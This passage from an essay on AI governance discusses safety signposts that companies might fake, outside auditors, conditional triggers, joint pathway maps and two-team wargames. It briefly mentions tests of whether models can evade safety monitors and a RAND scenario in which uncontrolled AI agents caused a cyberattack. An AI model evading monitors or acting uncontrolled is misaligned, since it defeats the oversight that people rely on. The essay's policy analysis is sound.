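| Promise that ends if both sides' auditors find the AI safe | 7 | 8.4 |

The last policy does best in both cases, leaving aside delay and the cost of the auditors. It keeps the useful part of an adaptive plan, the ability to change course when the facts change, but neither side can do so alone. Two governments could also agree to release each other from a rigid promise, though that would be harder under a 20-year ban designed to resist political pressure.

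### Better measurements

Using several signposts helps if a company can't fake them all in the same way. Suppose it has a 50% chance of making any one signpost look safe. With three independent signposts, the chance of fooling all three is 12.5%, but if one trick works on all of them, the chance stays at 50%. More signposts also mean more false alarms. If each of the three independent signposts has a 5% false-alarm rate and any one can start the response, the combined rate is about 14%.

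Kaplan's proposal, as Faisal describes it, combines three kinds of measurement: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning would still raise its capability score. No group of companies appears to have adopted a set like this as a shared trigger. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, but each used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes.

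Companies have tried outside measurement, but when METR did this work at Anthropic, readers still could not check much of the evidence. Kaplan now suggests placing outside auditors in the companies to check figures for models that outsiders can't use. This would reduce how much companies hide or game their figures, but an auditor who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Auditors also can't inspect a rival state's laboratories without that state's consent.

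### Conditional triggers and joint pathways

A planner can make a trigger depend on what others do, as A does with its promise in the example. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". AI company employees made the same point about companies and countries in a statement they signed in July, which The Decoder describes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also wrote that the tools for coordinating a slowdown did not exist yet.

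Anthropic never invoked the escape clause that depended on its rivals. Rival AI companies or states do not seem to have carried out a binding agreement of this kind yet, so the effect of such an agreement is unknown.

Such an agreement would need a notice period at least as long as the time the other side needs to prepare for a withdrawal. Suppose two countries agree to delay publishing highly capable open-weight models until their essential services have patched the weaknesses these models can find. If patching takes six months, 60 days' notice would be too short.

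Joint pathway maps would show such connections. In their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues found a few steps in this direction. A Dutch plan from 2015 showed separate pathways for different parties, and some researchers have mapped how decisions in one area affect another. But the review still lists the interaction between many parties at different levels as a challenge for future work.

In water planning, the Dutch regions may disagree about the IJsselmeer, but they share a national government that can impose a decision and compensate the losers. The United States and China have no government above them, so they would have to agree on the map, the measurements and the penalties themselves. A joint map could still show each side which of its actions the other would treat as racing. That might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not remove the temptation to race for a government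 that already understands the situation.

### Wargames in place of passive scenarios

The planner decides what everyone else will do in an ordinary scenario, but in a wargame other people make those decisions and may do something she would never have thought of.

Water managers have used games for years, mostly to introduce people to the method. Haasnoot and colleagues report that games prepare participants well for designing pathways. RAND's exercises are more relevant to AI. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times with different groups, who played senior American officials advising the president. Each session had two turns, and the players learned only in the second that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the scenario's cyberattack.

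The exercises showed that officials who had prepared several responses would still have needed a fast way to establish who was responsible, a need that a planner could easily have missed. But the exercises did not test how an opponent responds to a plan, because all the players were on the same side and the attackers followed a script.

Organisers testing a pathway map would need a second team that has read it. One team would play the government and follow the published triggers, while the other would play a rival state or an AI company and try to profit from them. If the second team kept finding the same way to avoid a trigger, the planner could change the trigger before a real company found the loophole. Finding even one loophole would be useful, although a few games could not show how often a plan would fail, because the results depend on who plays. RAND's sessions last two hours and require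 no preparation from the players, so even a version with two teams and some reading beforehand would be a small burden compared with a trigger that fails in use.
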